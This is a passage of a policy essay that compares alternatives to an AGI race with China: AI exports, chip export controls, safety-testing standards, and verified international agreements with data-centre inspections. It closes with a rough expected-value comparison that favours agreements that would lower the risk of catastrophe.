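Exports are the most direct substitute for racing. An American company can sell today's models and data centres abroad without hurrying to build AGI. Anthropic, which would profit from such sales, wants the government to promote them before Chinese suppliers become established. But exports do little to change buyers' laws on speech or surveillance, and they bring in money that companies may spend on building more capable models faster.

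Chip controls can widen the lead by slowing the rival instead of speeding up the leader. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter rules would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the rules. Anthropic competes with the companies these bills would hurt, but chip controls do have the advantage of not requiring American developers to take more risks.

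But controls make AI safer only if American companies then slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a racing country has two main aims, to hold back its competitors and to refuse to slow down itself. A country that did both would have a longer lead without being any more careful. China might also see the controls as proof that the United States wants to dominate it, and become less willing to negotiate. Amodei hopes to keep the controls while working with China on safety. That may be possible, but the controls were what Chinese officials wanted to discuss at the Geneva talks in 2024.

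Standards work is inexpensive and adds almost no danger, and standards for safety testing could affect how companies everywhere build AI. Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed, and a White House accord on "super intelligence" has recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. If other countries adopted the practice, an American company would have helped set an important rule by opening itself to outside inspection. Being a leading company probably helped Anthropic do this, but it didn't need to reach AGI first.

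Verified agreements would reduce danger the most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that countries could agree on mandatory safety tests, or agree not to build AGI until they know how to do so safely. Inspectors could watch the large data centres that frontier models need, and countries that broke the rules could face severe economic sanctions. Inspection might expose commercial or military secrets, and it would get harder if better methods let developers train dangerous models on less hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few detailed enforcement proposals exist.

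They are less sure about threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, the kind of deterrence Delaney examines. Such threats might buy time for negotiations, but a mistake about what was happening in one data centre could lead to a missile strike and then a nuclear war. They consider cooperation a much safer way to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

A verified agreement, like the nuclear treaties, would spread few political values, but the test covers safety as well as influence. In the weaker case, everything racing could win is worth 0.54 on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 100. An agreement that made catastrophe one percentage point less likely would be worth 1, almost twice as much.
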